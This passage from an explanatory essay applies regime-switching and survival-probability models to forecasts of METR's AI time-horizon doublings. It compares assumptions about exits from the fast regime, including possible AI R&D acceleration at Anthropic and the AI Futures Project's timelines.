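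Suppose q and r are both 10% a year and f is 0.9. The series then has a 70% chance of being fast in three years and a 54% chance in ten. The chances that the present spell continues unbroken until then are lower, at 66% and 31%, because the series can leave the fast regime and come back.

Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI, since the record contains at most a few switches from slow to fast. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau in AI would probably be temporary, and that progress afterward could be explosive because computing power would have kept getting cheaper during the plateau. If he is right, a forecast with r = 0 is too low over long periods. The example below still uses r = 0 to isolate the effect of q.

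### Three and ten years of time horizons

This worked example assumes that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months in the fast regime and every 7 months in the slow one. Daniel Kokotajlo used 4 months as his median in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach various milestones. The 7-month figure is slightly slower than METR's average since 2019, which includes the fast years. The example also assumes that the fast regime began in 2024 and is still going (f = 1), so under a uniform prior its chance of lasting h more years is 3/(3 + h). A year counts as fast only if the regime lasts to the end of it.

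The fast pace is 3 doublings a year, and the slow pace is 12/7, or about 1.7. The expected number of fast years in the next three is 3/4 + 3/5 + 3/6 = 1.85, so the expected number of doublings is

3 × 1.71 + 1.85 × (3 − 1.71) = 7.5

Without an exit there would be 9 doublings, and with an immediate exit there would be 5.1. The sum for ten years works the same way. The next table compares this average with two shortcuts that use a single value of q:

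| Treatment of q | Still fast after 3 years | Still fast after 10 years | Doublings in 3 years | Doublings in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, q = 0 | 100% | 100% | 9 | 30 |
| Posterior mean, q = 0.25 | 42% | 6% | 7.4 | 20.8 |
| Average over the posterior | 50% | 23% | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Immediate exit | 0% | 0% | 5.1 | 17.1 |

Plugging in the best estimate is the more serious mistake. It assumes that no exit will ever come because none came in two years, and it overstates the ten-year forecast by almost 8 doublings, a factor of about 200. Any straight-line extrapolation on a log scale makes the same mistake.

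Plugging in the posterior mean errs in the other direction. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1, so its mean is 0.25. The chance that the regime survives one year is 75% whether the forecaster uses the mean or averages the survival chances for the two values. Over ten years, the two values give survival chances of 0.6% and 35%, which average 18%, while the mean gives 6%. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the case where q is 0.1, so using the mean understates the chance of a long regime.

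The rule for counting years makes the forecasts slightly low. If the regime ends halfway through a year on average, the three-year forecast rises from 7.5 doublings to 7.8. Changing f has an even smaller effect. With a 90% chance that the series is still in the fast regime, the three-year forecast is 7.3 doublings.

### Average doublings and average levels

A forecaster might convert 7.5 doublings into growth by a factor of 184. That isn't the expected growth, which is much higher. These are the four possible outcomes after three years, with a starting horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable, and a working year of 2,000 hours:

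| Fast years | Chance | Doublings | Growth | Horizon in working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5.1 | 35-fold | 3 months |
| 1 | 15% | 6.4 | 86-fold | 8 months |
| 2 | 10% | 7.7 | 210-fold | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 50% | 9 | 512-fold | 4.1 years |

Weighting the growth factors by their chances gives an average of 299. This exceeds 184, the growth factor at the average number of doublings, because an extra doubling raises the level by more than a missing one lowers it. The gap widens with time. After ten years the average growth factor is about 265 million, 50 times the level at the average number of doublings. The 23% chance that the regime lasts all ten years contributes 94% of that average, so the average reflects this optimistic case much more than a typical one. A median or a range of outcomes is more useful.

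The ten-year figures are useful for comparing methods but not for describing AI. Even if the fast regime ended today, 17 doublings from 16 hours would give tasks that take a person more than a thousand working years. Nobody could time a human expert on such a task, and the measure would have become meaningless long before then. The survival probability can still be sensible at ten years even though the extrapolated task length is not.

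### Reaching a target

Often the forecaster has a target in mind and wants to know whether the regime will last long enough to reach it. If the target is T years away at the fast pace, the chance is 3/(3 + T). From a 16-hour horizon the results are:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | T, years at the fast pace | Chance the regime lasts that long | Years needed if the regime ends now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
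| One working month | 3.4 | 1.1 | 73% | 2.0 |
| One working year | 7.0 | 2.3 | 56% | 4.1 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 3.4 | 47% | 6.0 |

The last column shows the limit on how much the duration can matter. Each doubling takes 7/4 as long in the slow regime, so leaving the fast regime can delay the target by at most 75% of T. If an analyst gives a one-year horizon a 56% chance of arriving in 2.3 years, the other 44% is the chance that it arrives up to 1.8 years later, not that it never arrives.

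That limit assumes that progress would return to its old pace after the fast regime ends. If it fell instead to one doubling a year, reaching the one-year horizon could take seven years, and the expected number of doublings in the next three years would drop from 7.5 to 6.7. The prior on when the fast regime ends matters about as much over three years, since replacing the uniform prior with one borrowed from the machine-learning methods raises the expected number from 7.5 to 8.4.

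### Exits to a faster regime

The two-state model allows only one kind of exit, a return to slow progress. But 2024 may itself have been an exit from one regime to a faster one, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause another. Let q_up be the yearly chance of moving to a faster regime and q_down the chance of moving to a slower one, so that q = q_up + q_down. Then

P(the regime ends upward within h years) = (q_up/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^h)

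The formula for ending downward has q_down in the numerator instead of q_up. Statisticians call the upward and downward exits competing risks. The total chance of an exit, q, determines how long the regime is likely to last, and the ratio u = q_up/q is the probability that the exit is upward.

The record contains very little information about u. A year without an exit is equally probable whatever the split, so the years of uninterrupted fast progress cancel out of the calculation, and only exits count. With a uniform prior on u, the average after some exits is

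(1 + upward exits) / (2 + all exits)

The next table shows how the result depends on which exits the analyst counts. Its last column assumes that in the faster regime the horizon doubles every 2 months, twice as fast as it does now.

| Exits counted | Upward | Downward | Average u | 95% interval for u | Expected doublings in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3% to 98% | 10.0 |
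| The 2024 acceleration | 1 | 0 | 67% | 16% to 99% | 10.8 |
| Two AI winters | 0 | 2 | 25% | 1% to 71% | 8.8 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 40% | 7% to 81% | 9.5 |

The forecast was 7.5 doublings without upward exits. With them, it is above 9 in three of these four rows, and 9 is the figure for a regime that never ends. Upward and downward exits offset each other when u is about 30%, and a forecaster who thinks upward exits are more likely than that should expect more progress than a straight line gives. An extrapolation with q = 0 can therefore be close to the right average by accident, but it omits the range, which now runs from 5.1 to 18 doublings.

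A seemingly neutral prior can also distort the forecast. Hamilton's Dirichlet prior extends naturally to several destinations, but giving one imaginary observation to each of the three outcomes (stay, up and down) gives exits two in total, instead of the one they would get if there were a single kind of exit. After two years without an exit, the chance of three more years at the present pace falls from 50% to 29%, only because the analyst split one kind of exit into two. Separate priors on q and u avoid this.

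### A possible third regime since October 2025

A third regime may already have begun at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study of how much AI has sped up the company's own research. The study used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025 the scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

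*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

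Which AI models are counted matters as much as the method. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos arrived, and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A switching model would treat a single jump as one unusual quarter and a higher rate as a new regime. The ECI's gains for released models from all companies stayed close to the average of the existing fast state in the three quarters to mid-2026.

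An analyst has to decide what to do with this evidence, and the forecasts differ widely. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the present pace lasts three more years is:

- 50% if the speed-up is variation within the regime that began in 2024.
- 40% if a new regime began in October 2025 and nothing carries over from the one before it, since one year of survival gives 2/(2 + h).
- 20% if a new regime began then with the same exit probability as the previous one, because the record since 2024 then has one exit in two years.

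The 20% mostly reflects the chance that a series that has just changed pace will soon do so again, and it doesn't mean that a slowdown is likely. Until the released models show the same acceleration, the evidence for a new regime across the field is weak, though it is stronger for Anthropic.

### How published forecasts treat persistence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, extrapolates METR's time horizons against the combined effect of compute and better algorithms instead of calendar time, and has no exit probability. The trend bends down if the growth of compute, research staff and other inputs slows, and up if AI begins to do more of the research. The group expects growth in compute and labour to slow the further out its model projects. It runs many simulations with different parameters, so uncertainty about the pace enters through the inputs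 and not as a random change of regime. This gives the slowdown a cause, which a Markov-switching model lacks, but the forecaster has to guess the future path of every input.

In the same post, Kokotajlo raised the alternative of treating new paradigms as a yearly percentage chance of a change in slope, which would be a constant exit probability. He suspected that the fast pace since 2024 came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Developers can't sustain that increase once reinforcement learning uses most of their compute, so he leaned towards a return to the long-run rate. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

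If that means a chance of just over one half within two years, the yearly exit probability is at least 29%. The fast regime had lasted one full year at the time, so the uniform prior also gave a 50% chance of an exit within two years. His judgement about causes and the calculation from one year of data agreed almost exactly, although neither was strong evidence. He also estimated that, with his other parameters unchanged, AI would fully automate coding at a leading company in 2030 if the 4-month doubling continued, and in 2034 under a steady exponential trend.

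The slowdown had not come by April 2026. The group then shortened its 5.5-month estimate of the doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new data changed the estimated pace, which is step 1 of the calculation above, but the updates do not include a probability that this pace will end.

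By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added a simpler model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current speed-up was 2 times, that the amount above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that full automation would come at 20 times. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. At a constant doubling time, this takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. Under the survival probability used here, the fast regime has a 63% chance of lasting those 21 months. An immediate slowdown in the same 7-to-4 proportion would move the date to about September 2029.

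The group has also stated that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude pauses and regulation, which are among the more likely causes of an exit. Readers who quote its dates as unconditional predictions leave out part of q.

METR's assessment changed these forecasts more than the previous year's data had. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one observed a chance of about 4%. Afterwards the group's forecasters all expected an AI that can do all AI research better than people to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below one half. He also warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration produce large differences in dates. One unlikely event is weak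 evidence about whether Kokotajlo's 4% was too low, but it does show the drawback of a model in which the fast regime can only give way to a slower one.

### What to report with an estimate

A duration estimate for AI depends so much on its assumptions that a reader needs them in order to use the number. For the time-horizon example, the report should include:

- **The definition.** The regime is a doubling time of about 4 months in METR's 50% time horizon, starting in 2024.
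- **The exits counted.** The example has two full years and no exits. It treats the possible speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 as variation within the regime.
- **The prior.** It is uniform on the yearly exit probability. If the prior comes from other spells, the report should name them and say how many exits they are worth.
- **The interval.** The median time left is 3 years, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 4 months to 27 years. The mean is infinite, so the report should leave it out.
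- **The pace after an exit.** The example assumes a return to 7-month doublings. Over three years this gives 7.5 doublings, compared with 6.7 if the pace falls to one doubling a year and 10 if half of all exits lead to 2-month doublings.
- **The sensitivity.** The chance of three more fast years is 50% under the uniform prior, 66% under the Jeffreys prior and 76% under the prior borrowed from machine-learning methods. It is 20% if October 2025 counts as an exit and the new regime has the same exit probability as the old one.
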